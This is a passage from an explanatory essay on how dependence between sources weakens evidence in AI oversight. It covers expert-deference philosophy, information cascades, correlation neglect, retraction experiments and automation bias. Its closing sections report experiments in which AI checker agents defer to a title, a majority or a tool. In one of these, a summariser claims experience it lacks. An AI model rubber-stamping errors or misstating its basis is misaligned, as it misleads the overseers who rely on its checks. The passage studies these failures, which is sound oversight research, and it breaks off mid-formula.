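Barnett adds that we should judge dependence separately for each opinion, because a source may copy one answer and work out another itself. The outside evaluator in the earlier virus example wrote its own 40 questions but took the developer's word about the effects of extra training, so its agreement is evidence about the scores but not about those effects.

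### Coady's defence of followers

Goldman claims that followers add nothing. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls this the "non-independence principle" and argues that it is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain that Goldman assumes a claim is no more probable after both reports than after the first alone. Coady replies that these probabilities measure how strongly it is rational to believe something on the evidence, and that a follower's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence. For example, people who trust a certain weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters.

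Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they would be well placed to know which colleagues deserved trust. Their agreement would therefore give the public a further reason to believe the claim.

The worked example can include followers of this kind. Suppose the 0.20 chance of passing an unsafe system is an average over two types of evaluator. Five in six are careful and pass 5% of unsafe systems, while one in six is careless and passes 95% of them. Both types pass 95% of safe systems. A hospital group cannot test AI systems, but it can judge evaluators fairly well. It endorses 90% of the favourable reports from careful evaluators and 30% of those from careless ones.

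A favourable report on an unsafe system probably came from a careless evaluator, and the hospital group is less likely to endorse a careless evaluator's report. The group endorses a "safe" report with probability 0.80 if the system is safe and 0.425 if it is not. Because the first probability is 1.88 times the second, the endorsement raises the official's confidence that the system is safe from 95% to 97.3%, although the group never examined the system.

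Coady is therefore right that a follower can add evidence. But Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because 0.80 is greater than 0.425 and the hospital group is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection counts against Goldman's informal picture of followers but not against his mathematics.

Barnett makes a similar reply using the example of an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer after checking that she is good at logic. If onlookers don't know the result of Chad's check, they can infer from his copying that Beth passed the check. If they already know the result, they learn nothing from the copying. Likewise, if the hospital group had published its opinion of the evaluator beforehand, the evaluator's report alone would have brought the official to 97.3%, and the later endorsement would have added nothing.

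How much evidence followers add in practice depends on how well they can judge experts. Alexandra notes that even laypeople can judge experts by their qualifications and peer-reviewed papers, though these have the usual weaknesses of credentials. A second hospital group that endorses the report because the first one did adds no evidence about the evaluator either.

Coady makes the bolder claim that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on what they find plausible and drop the rest. Alexandra objects that members of a group that shares a false belief find rumours that fit the belief plausible and pass them on. Research on workplace rumours has found that they tend to be accurate and become more so over time, but Alexandra points out that workers often have a stake in the truth, know which colleagues are reliable and may have relevant information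 of their own. AI evaluators might give the same scrutiny to a rumour that a certain test is sound, since some of them have probably tried the test, but probably not to a rumour about a developer's unpublished experiment.

### Whether independent groups are more reliable

Goldman compared one source with two. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén compares two groups of experts of the same size and tries to prove that agreement in the more autonomous group is better evidence of the truth. Experts are autonomous, in Dellsén's sense, to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence their own. They may still consider each other's evidence and arguments, and may even privately believe what a colleague tells them, if they set it aside when they speak as experts, as a doctor does when giving a second opinion.

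Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The result is 1 if their verdicts are unrelated and higher if they tend to accept the same claims. To compare two groups fairly, the proof assumes that each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim, and that both groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true.

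By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true, given that everyone in a group accepts it, is

P(H) × P(all accept | H) / P(all accept)

Both groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim, so the numerator is the same for both. Members of the more dependent group accept the claim together more often, so their denominator is larger. This makes the ratio smaller and their agreement weaker evidence.

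The algebra is correct, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the result depends entirely on the assumption about true claims. The dependent group agrees more often overall. If it agrees no more often on true claims, all its extra agreement must be on false ones, so the assumption guarantees that the group is less reliable. Wright then replaces this assumption with one that looks just as fair, that both groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is *false*. All the extra agreement is now on true claims, and the dependent group is more reliable.

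For example, two evaluators who have the error rates used above and work separately both report "safe" for 90.25% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones. Suppose another two have the same individual error rates, but discussing their results leads both to report "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones. The second pair is more dependent by Dellsén's measure, at 1.20 against 1.14. Yet when both report "safe", they are right slightly more often, 98.96% of the time compared with 98.90% for the first pair.

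Wright put the objection to Dellsén, who replied that the proof concerns only cases in which both groups have already agreed, so it does not matter whether dependence helps a group reach agreement. Wright answers that the result still reverses in those cases under the other assumption. Dellsén's paper also offers a weaker assumption, which allows the dependent group to agree more often on true claims as long as its extra dependence is large enough to outweigh that advantage. Wright thinks this shows only that the dependent groups that are less reliable are less reliable.

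Wright is correct about the proof, but Dellsén's conclusion still holds for plain copying. When one evaluator copies another, both report "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, compared with 90.25% and 4% when they evaluate separately. Copying therefore makes them slightly more likely to agree that a safe system is safe, but five times as likely to agree that an unsafe one is. To know whether dependence does harm, an official has to find out whether the evaluators exchanged arguments or only verdicts.

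Wright defends autonomy on the grounds that groups that examine a claim from more relevant viewpoints are less likely to accept it by mistake, a mechanism Wright calls critical triangulation. If Iris accepts a claim because Jill does, nobody checks it against what Iris knows and Jill doesn't, so the group misses any objection that only Iris could have raised. Autonomy helps little if the experts are all alike, since ten identical experts who each decide alone would only check the same evidence ten times. For example, Wright expects three US Federal Reserve macroeconomists assessing a policy's long-term effect on unemployment to miss more errors than one of them working with an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

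Wright concedes that critical triangulation may not operate in every group and that other mechanisms could have the opposite effect. Wright also doesn't estimate how many errors an extra viewpoint would catch. Both philosophers consider only unanimous groups, whereas an official may have to interpret four favourable reports and one unfavourable one.

### How a queue of sensible people goes wrong

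Coady accepts that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, and finds that truth in economists' work on information cascades. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who make the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy the others, whatever that person's own evidence suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in the same year.

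In a simple model, regulators decide one after another whether to approve the same AI system. Before any testing, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each regulator runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the tests are conditionally independent. A regulator who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first regulator has only its own test, so it approves if the test is favourable and rejects if it is not. Everyone else can work out the test result from the decision.
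2. Suppose the first regulator approved. The second also approves if its own test is favourable. If its test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the second regulator approved too. The third knows that the first test was favourable and that the second probably was. Even if its own test is unfavourable, the system is still 57% likely to be safe, so the third regulator approves.
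4. The fourth regulator can see that the third would have approved in any case and learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third was and also approves, as does everyone after it.

If the first two regulators had both rejected the system, everyone after them would have rejected it for the same reasons. If they had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out, and the third regulator would have been in the same position as the first.

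After two regulators, the probability of a cascade on the right answer is 0.7 × 1.7 / 2, or 59.5%, and the probability of a cascade on the wrong answer is 0.3 × 1.3 / 2, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process starts again with the next two regulators and the same probabilities. Eventually, 75.3% of queues end in a cascade on the right answer and 24.7% in a cascade on the wrong one. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten regulators is about 1 in 2,500.

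A thousand regulators in a queue are therefore right only slightly more often than one regulator with one test. Better tests help, but even if each test were right 90% of the time, about 6% of queues would settle on the wrong answer. Each regulator reasons correctly and makes the choice most likely to be right, but that choice gives the regulators behind it no new evidence.

The regulators do much better if they all vote before seeing each other's choices. With tests that are right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three regulators is right 78.4% of the time, which beats a queue of any length. This rises to 92.2% with 11 regulators and 97.4% with 21. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

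Regulators who must decide one after another can get a similar benefit by publishing their test results along with their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared a queue in which people see only earlier actions with one in which they see all the earlier evidence. The two queues develop identically until a cascade begins. After that, people who see only actions keep making the same choice, while those who see the evidence eventually switch if enough of it favors the other choice.

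Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. Suppose that after 1,000 approvals somebody publishes one unfavourable test, no more accurate than each regulator's own. The next regulator knows that the 1,000 approvals reflect only about two tests. If its own test is also unfavourable, it will reject the system. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain sudden changes in fashion and public opinion. In oversight, one published test can end a cascade of mistaken approvals, provided that people realise how little evidence the earlier approvals contained.

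The model is much simpler than real oversight. In the model, everyone has equally good evidence, sees every earlier decision and understands exactly how the others reasoned. Real regulators can also ask each other for reasons, and they have to pay for their tests. A regulator who expects to follow the others anyway has little reason to pay for a test, so a real queue may contain even less evidence than the model suggests. The first regulator in the model also cannot withdraw its decision, but researchers have studied retraction in networks with separate models. Economists have tested in laboratories whether people behave as the model predicts.

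Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, propose treating cascades as a matter of epistemic cooperation, or cooperation in finding the truth. In the example, a regulator that follows the queue and keeps its own test result private loses nothing, but everyone behind it would have benefited from seeing the result. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review three decades of research and conclude that people who observe each other may combine their information efficiently, make inaccurate decisions or, in a cascade, stop learning altogether.

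### How many sources a group is worth

The vote works so well because the regulators' errors are independent. If all 21 used the same flawed question set, the majority could be wrong as often as any one of them. Most groups fall between these extremes, and statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent sources such a group is equivalent to.

Suppose that n evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Their estimates are scattered around the true value with the same variance, v, which is the average squared error. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If the errors were unrelated, the average of the n estimates would have a variance of v/n. With correlation r, the variance is larger:

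(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of sources is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be equally accurate. Setting v divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten evaluators with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred are equivalent to only 1.98, and the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. Reducing the correlation helps much more. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.1 are also equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, so an official could replace the ten with these two without losing accuracy.

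The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, but it can also be a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts. The evaluator that copies half the time has an error correlation of 0.5 with the one it copies, so the two count as 1.33 separate sources under the formula. This is close to the result of the likelihood calculation, in which their agreement counts as about 1.31 separate reports.

The formula requires r, which people can measure directly only on questions whose answers they eventually learn. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes on such questions. But a correlation measured on ordinary questions may not hold for rare dangers, where evaluators may all depend on the same few experts or the same untested assumption.

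The formula also ignores any constant error shared by every evaluator. Suppose all evaluators put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities and underestimate its true score by 10 points on average. If their remaining errors are unrelated, r is 0 and a hundred evaluators count as a hundred sources. Their average would be very precise but still about 10 points too low.

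## Experiments on how people use sources, consensus and corrections

The regulators in the cascade model reason perfectly, but people don't. In experiments by economists and psychologists, people in similar situations sometimes stick to their own evidence when they should follow others, and sometimes follow a crowd that knows less than they do.

### Whether people follow others too much

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenters picked one of two urns without revealing which. Participants took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from the urn and then publicly predicting which urn it was, earning money if they were right. When the early predictions agreed, a later participant whose own ball suggested the other urn was more likely to be right by following the others. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where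 following the others was rational.

This shows that people can follow others when they should, but not that they do so often enough. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. They covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage from the study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. Weizsäcker estimated the best choice in each situation from the results themselves, which accounted for the mistakes earlier players actually made. When following the others was the better choice, participants failed to do so more than half the time. The average participant abandoned their own evidence only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1, although anything worse than even odds should have been enough.

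Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, accept the direction of this result but think Weizsäcker exaggerated its size. The experimenters had told participants how accurate the private evidence was, but Weizsäcker estimated its accuracy from the draws that happened to come up, which can be misleading when a situation occurred only a few times. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tried this method on simulated players who correctly understood how everyone else behaved, and it made those players look too attached to their own evidence.

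They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often participants followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |
| How likely their own evidence had to be wrong before most of them abandoned it | 68% | 61% |

According to the second analysis, participants made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have followed their own evidence. When they should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what they could have, because many of their mistakes were in close cases that cost them little. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues conclude that people are "moderately successful in learning from others". They also mention a later experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

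Both analyses are reasons not to assume that people who oversee AI systems defer too much. Telling reviewers to trust their own judgement may make their decisions worse if they already give it too much weight. But we can learn little from the standard game about a reviewer whose evidence is much better than everyone else's, which is where deference could do the most harm.

In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven players guessed in turn which of two answers was correct, each with a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Other participants saw these guesses and then guessed in private. Each of them also had a clue that was right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time, and knew how accurate it was.

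Participants with the best clues, which were right 86% of the time, should never have followed the crowd. A run of identical guesses contained at most about two clues' worth of evidence, however long it was, because later players were copying. Two clues that are each right two-thirds of the time give odds of 4 to 1, while one clue that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1. Yet the average participant with an 86% clue sided with the majority once it was ahead by four or more guesses. Because of these mistakes, participants with the best clues did worse than they would have if they had never seen anyone else's guess.

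Participants with the weakest clues made the opposite mistake. When a single guess contradicted their clue, the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive to follow the clue, but they followed the guess only slightly more often than the clue.

If people behave like this in an oversight pipeline, those with weak evidence will object too often and those with strong evidence won't object often enough. For example, an evaluator who has found a serious fault in a model may keep quiet after seeing five favourable reports, even if four of them only repeat the first. However, the experiments used abstract guessing games, and a professional evaluator can also ask the others what they tested.

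### Counting one source several times

People can trust a crowd too much because they don't notice that its members share a source. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating reports as independent when they partly rest on the same information.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) designed a test in which the right way to combine reports is known. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

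One group of participants saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's estimate of 12 and reports of 10.5, 11 and 6 from three "intermediaries", each of which had averaged A's estimate with one of the others. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the original numbers, for instance by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because A's estimate would have 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

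The appendix to the published version of Enke and Zimmermann's paper reports scores from 0, for participants who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for those who ignored it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate ones. A score of 0.68 means giving A's estimate about half of the total weight. The first group also earned less, averaging €10.25 compared with €12.92.

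Averages hide large differences between people. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% of those who saw overlapping reports corrected for the overlap almost perfectly, and the other 83% ignored most of it.

Tripling the payment for accuracy hardly changed the median, which was 0.65, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds. Trading with others didn't help either. In that experiment, 288 people traded assets whose value they had to estimate in the same way. Those who received overlapping reports had a median score of 0.69, even though they learned the true value after every round. The 2013 paper reports that their mistakes also moved prices, which were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when the estimate was low.

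A short hint worked far better than money. When the instructions told participants to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what this implied for their reports, the median score fell to 0.09. It fell to zero when the instructions advised participants to average the four computers' estimates, and also in a simpler version of the task. So most participants could do the arithmetic but had not realised they needed to.

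In another version, the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, and nearly all participants corrected for this. Similarly, people may find it easier to correct for a developer's exaggeration than for the overlap between three honest reports that all rely on the same developer.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 adults in the United States. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A third of them read four favourable articles that each cited a different expert, plus one unfavourable article. Another third read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. The rest read one favourable and one unfavourable article.

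Four articles citing one expert raised participants' confidence almost as much as four articles citing four experts. If participants had counted experts, the second group would have been no more confident than the third, because both had heard from one expert on each side. Participants in every group were good at picking out the names of the experts they had read about, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

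| What participants read | Increase in agreement from four separate sources | Increase from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| The news articles, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| The news articles, counting only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
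| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

The increases in the table are relative to people who read one report on each side.

Coady's point about followers offers one defence of the participants, since four journalists might all have chosen the same expert because the expert was good. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students to make this less plausible, and the result barely changed. They concede that readers could still have thought the students picked the most persuasive source. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment is stronger on this point because its intermediaries followed a fixed rule and made no choices.

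Yousif and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between separate and shared sources in the first four rows, but this does not prove that people ignored the distinction. The fourth row has only about 40 people in each group, and its 6-point gap could reflect a partial correction that the experiment was too small to detect. After excluding the highest and lowest fifths of ratings in the third experiment, the researchers found that participants partly discounted the shared source.

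The clearest exception involved four articles that all relied on one student who claimed to have seen a bear. Readers gave the repetition little weight. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly. People may understand that repeating an eyewitness's story doesn't add another witness, yet treat repeated expert analysis as a sign that others have considered it and agree. If so, repeated verdicts that a model is safe will mislead officials more easily than repeated reports that it deleted a file.

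A list of sources may not be enough to prevent the mistake. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable, but even they were not measurably better at telling the two cases apart. Enke and Zimmermann's hint probably worked because it made participants think about how the overlap affected the numbers. An official may therefore need an explicit statement that three reports all depend on one training experiment, not just three reference lists that name the same developer.

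*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* describes an experiment in which 78 US adults judged 60 real claims after reading social media posts about them. Almost all participants moved their beliefs towards the consensus in the posts.

### Why people under-react to retractions

Psychologists have found that people often fail to give up the confidence a report gave them when its source withdraws it. They call this the continued influence effect, in which false information still affects people's thinking after they have accepted a correction as true. In an early demonstration from 1994, Johnson and Seifert asked participants to explain how a fire had started, and found that they still relied on information that had since been discredited. Two later meta-analyses, by Chan and colleagues in 2017 and by Walter and Tukachinsky in 2020, combined many experiments on subjects from advertising to retracted science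 and found that corrections reduce false beliefs without fully removing them.

Researchers can't easily tell from such experiments whether people are making a mistake. Someone who still suspects the discredited cause of a fire may doubt the correction, or may think investigators had some grounds for the first report. To measure an error, researchers need to know how much a correction should change people's minds.

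In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) designed an experiment in which the right answer can be calculated. A computer puts five balls in a box. One is the "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and the other four are "noise balls", two of each colour. The participant estimates the probability that the truth ball is yellow.

1. The computer draws a ball, shows its colour and puts it back. The participant does not learn whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. A yellow draw therefore raises the probability that the truth ball is yellow from 50% to 60%.
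2. The computer draws again. If this ball is also yellow, the probability rises to about 69%.
3. The computer then either draws another ball or picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals what kind of ball it was. If that draw was a noise ball, the participant has received a retraction. The draw no longer counts as evidence, and the probability goes back to 60%.
4. A new blue draw at this point would also bring the probability back to 60%, because it cancels out one of the yellow draws.

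The retraction and the blue draw should therefore change people's beliefs by the same amount. Gonçalves and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,212 participants, 366 of whom did the version described here. In that version, beliefs moved about 50% less after retractions than after equivalent new draws. Someone who would have gone from 69% to 60% after seeing a blue ball would typically go only to about 65% after a retraction. Participants also remained more confident than if they had never seen the retracted draw.

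Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process. A blue ball is evidence about the truth ball by itself. To use the news that the second draw was noise, the participant has to remember what colour that draw was and work out what to believe without it. Participants took longer to respond to retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, because they could go back to their previous answer.

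The experiment excludes several rival explanations, at least for this task. Participants had no political or personal reason to prefer yellow and no grounds to distrust the computer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes, cannot explain the result either, because it should affect a blue draw and an equivalent retraction equally. The effect persisted among participants who stated their beliefs only at the end of each round, so it does not arise only because people find it hard to abandon evidence they have acted on. It was no weaker among those who understood the instructions best, and rewording the retractions did not remove it.

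The finding that retractions are less effective is more secure than the explanation for it. Gonçalves and colleagues registered that prediction before running their first experiment, but added the formal hypothesis about complexity later. They ran two of the four experiments in response to reviewers, without registering them in advance. Slow and variable answers show that participants found retractions difficult, but don't prove that the difficulty caused the whole shortfall in effectiveness. Outside the laboratory, poor memory, loyalty and distrust probably add to the shortfall.

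Real retractions also differ from the laboratory ones in how results are chosen for checking. In the laboratory, the computer chose a draw at random, whereas an evaluator usually re-examines a result because someone suspects a problem. If the evaluator checks ten results and withdraws only one, the other nine become more credible, so a reader who stays fairly confident after the withdrawal may be responding correctly. The laboratory result applies most directly to a reader who doesn't know what else the evaluator checked.

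Even so, an evaluator that withdraws a finding should not expect the announcement alone to undo the effect of the original report. Suppose a software bug inflated a model's score for refusing dangerous requests. If the notice says only "please disregard the March result", readers have to work out what they would have believed without that result. The evaluator could state what the remaining tests support, and could also repeat the test and publish the new score. The experiment included neither remedy, and publishing a new score may help less than one would hope, because participants also responded less to new draws that came after a retraction.

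Evaluators need not fear that correcting a false claim will strengthen people's belief in it. A well-known 2010 study reported this effect in some people, but Gonçalves and colleagues note that later research has mostly failed to reproduce it. They also argue that the weakness of retractions is relevant to deciding whether to publish. Evaluators therefore have a reason to check a surprising result before releasing it, even if they could easily withdraw it later.

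### Following a machine against one's own evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. People who review the work of model judges are at risk of both.

One of March and Ziegelmeyer's follow-up experiments tests the first of these in a simple form. Participants again held private clues and watched a series of guesses, but this time computers made the guesses, and participants knew that the computers used the best possible strategy. Participants with the strongest clues followed a crowd of people too readily, and a crowd of computers even more readily. March and Ziegelmeyer classed 44% of participants as conformists, meaning they tended to follow others too much, when the guesses came from computers, compared with 34% when they came from people.

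The participants correctly assumed that the computers would not blunder, but they wrongly treated every guess as fresh evidence. A computer using the best strategy will copy its predecessors as soon as copying improves its chance of being right. In another of the experiments, participants saw the clues themselves instead of guesses based on them, and only 14% were conformists. Showing reviewers the evidence behind a machine's verdict may therefore protect them better than assuring them that the machine is reliable.

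The same experiment also shows a benefit of trusting machines. Participants with weak or moderate clues learned fairly well from short runs of guesses by computers. When the guesses came from people, these participants underestimated how much evidence the guesses contained and stuck to their own clues. The share of dissenters, who gave their own evidence too much weight, was 16% with computers and 49% with people.

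These computers followed a fixed rule that participants had good reason to trust, whereas a model judge makes mistakes that nobody can fully predict. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the same people can rely on a machine too much or too little, depending on how good their own evidence is. Measuring how often reviewers agree with the machine is therefore not enough to tell whether they have automation bias.

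Suppose a model judge grades 100 answers and gets 90 right. One reviewer accepts every grade, leaving 10 errors. Another overrules 15 grades, of which 6 were wrong and 9 were right, leaving 13 errors. The second reviewer looks more independent but is less accurate. However, if the judge's 10 errors were all dangerous answers it had marked harmless, catching 6 of them could well be worth 9 false alarms.

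## Experiments on AI models that judge, check or cite

Developers and evaluators often use one AI model to check another's work. The checking model adds protection only if it objects to bad work more often than to good work. Researchers can test this by planting an error, varying who appears to vouch for it, and counting how often the checking model lets it through.

### A medical team that deferred to a title

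Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a medical team from five AI agents. An agent in this sense is an AI model with an assigned role that receives messages, does its part of a task and passes on the result. The team had to treat a 58-year-old man with severe pneumonia. Plan A, a combination of antibiotics, followed the clinical guidelines. Plan B was a single antibiotic, ciprofloxacin. The agents worked in a fixed order:

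1. A data agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. A guideline agent applied the clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A.
3. A senior clinician recommended Plan B. The researchers had instructed this agent to favour common diagnoses and distrust "paper data".
4. An auditor checked for allergies, drugs the patient must not take and dosing errors.
5. A summariser issued the final plan.

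The researchers ran the team ten times without telling the auditor or the summariser anything about the clinician's standing. Both agents supported Plan A every time. In ten more runs, the researchers told both agents that the clinician was highly experienced and that authorities can be wrong. Both agents then supported Plan B every time, although they had not been instructed to follow the clinician and the medical evidence was the same.

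The summariser's explanations also changed. Without the label, it objected that ciprofloxacin alone might miss some likely bacteria, and that 15% of local samples were resistant to that class of drug. With the label, it acknowledged the guidelines but still recommended ciprofloxacin with "very high" confidence, partly because this matched "my experience in similar contexts", which it did not have. A doctor who received this plan would know that it had passed an audit, but not that the auditor's support depended on a job title.

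The auditor made the switch partly because Huang and colleagues had limited it to procedural checks, which a plan can pass even if it is the worse treatment. The summariser had more freedom to choose and still made the same switch.

Ten runs out of ten is strong evidence about this one patient. If the label made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 92,000 experiments. At 95% confidence, the team would choose the wrong plan at least 69% of the time with the label and at most 31% of the time without it.

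The runs are much weaker evidence about other patients, because repeating one case shows how much the agents' answers vary between runs but not between cases. The agents might have resisted if Plan B had been more obviously dangerous, or if the researchers had worded the label differently. Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, which fits this case but may not fit others. Some of their other experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind current models.

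We also can't tell from the experiment whether deference does more harm than good, because the clinician was always wrong. Suppose a real clinician overrules the guidelines in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A summariser that always defers to the clinician makes 20 mistakes, while one that always follows the guidelines makes 80. But the summariser that defers can't catch any of the clinician's 20 mistakes, so it isn't a check on the clinician.

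### Following the larger group

The size of a group can influence agents, as titles can. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten agents debated how to fix an overheating phone while a moderator listened and made the decision. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the phone down, while engineers who had read diagnostic logs correctly blamed a software bug. The researchers varied which group was larger and which plan the moderator favoured at the start.

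| Larger group | Plan the moderator first favoured | Runs that ended with the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Seven analysts, against three engineers | Wrong plan | 2 of 4 |
| Seven analysts, against three engineers | Right plan | 4 of 4 |
| Seven engineers, against three analysts | Wrong plan | 1 of 4 |
| Seven engineers, against three analysts | Right plan | 0 of 4 |

The moderator chose the wrong plan in six of the eight runs with an analyst majority and in one of the eight with an engineer majority. Oddly, with an analyst majority, the moderator did better when it started with the wrong plan, but four runs per row are too few to explain why.

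Following a majority can be sensible when its members have separate evidence. Here the analysts all relied on the same kind of evidence, customer complaints about heat and battery life, so seven of them were hardly more informative than three, and none had looked for the cause.

### Agents that repeat a tool's answer

An agent can also defer to software. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects. Each agent could read a paper's title and abstract and consult a prediction tool, a separate program trained on a network of 169,000 papers linked by citations. The tool gave a predicted subject, a score that flagged likely mistakes and some information about the paper's links.

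The agents ran on small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When this model had the tool, its answers matched the tool's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the type of paper. They matched its own answers without any tool only 17% to 37% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers gave another agent a lookup tool instead, which listed the subjects of linked papers where known. The table shows how often each method found the right subject.

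| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with prediction tool | Prediction tool alone | Agent with no tool | Agent with lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

The agent was right to trust the tool over its own reading, since the tool was more accurate in every row, but it added nothing to the tool's answers. In 83% of cases it made a single request and took the predicted subject without checking the score that flagged likely mistakes. An official who received matching answers from the tool and the agent would therefore have only one independent opinion.

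Wang and Vemuri also conclude that stronger models defer more. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. However, the smallest model's disagreements with the tool made it 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the tool alone, so part of the trend is that larger models are better at using a tool properly. Nearly all of the rise also came between the two smaller models, and even the largest is very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue among frontier models.

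The agents' instructions told them to consult their tools before answering, but this does not explain why they adopted the tools' answers so completely. The researchers also say that the agent ignored a better alternative, the lookup tool, which did better when most linked papers shared a subject. But the agent with the prediction tool could not have chosen the lookup tool, because it did not have it.

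Wang and Vemuri tested a simple rule for when an agent should ignore the prediction tool. They used the lookup answer whenever enough of the linked papers shared a subject, and the prediction tool's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% on papers whose links mostly shared their subject but fell on the others, and overall it slipped from 48.1% to 47.5%. A test on a single sample had suggested a gain of 7 points, which disappeared when they used five.

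More elaborate rules hardly helped. Someone who knew the answers and always picked the best of the agents' three attempts would have scored about 66%. The best rules based on common warning signs, such as low confidence, recovered only a sixth to a third of the gap between 48% and 66%. Telling an agent to be more sceptical will therefore achieve little if the agent has no information that separates the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

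### How one error reaches every agent

Errors can spread further when agents reuse each other's work. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested six popular software packages for building teams of agents. They put one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

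The error reached every agent in five of the six packages. Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, so giving an agent the job of checking did not reliably stop the error.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula similar to those for infectious disease. If k of the agents that send messages to a colleague have adopted the error, the chance that the colleague adopts it in the next round is

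1 − (1 − b)^k

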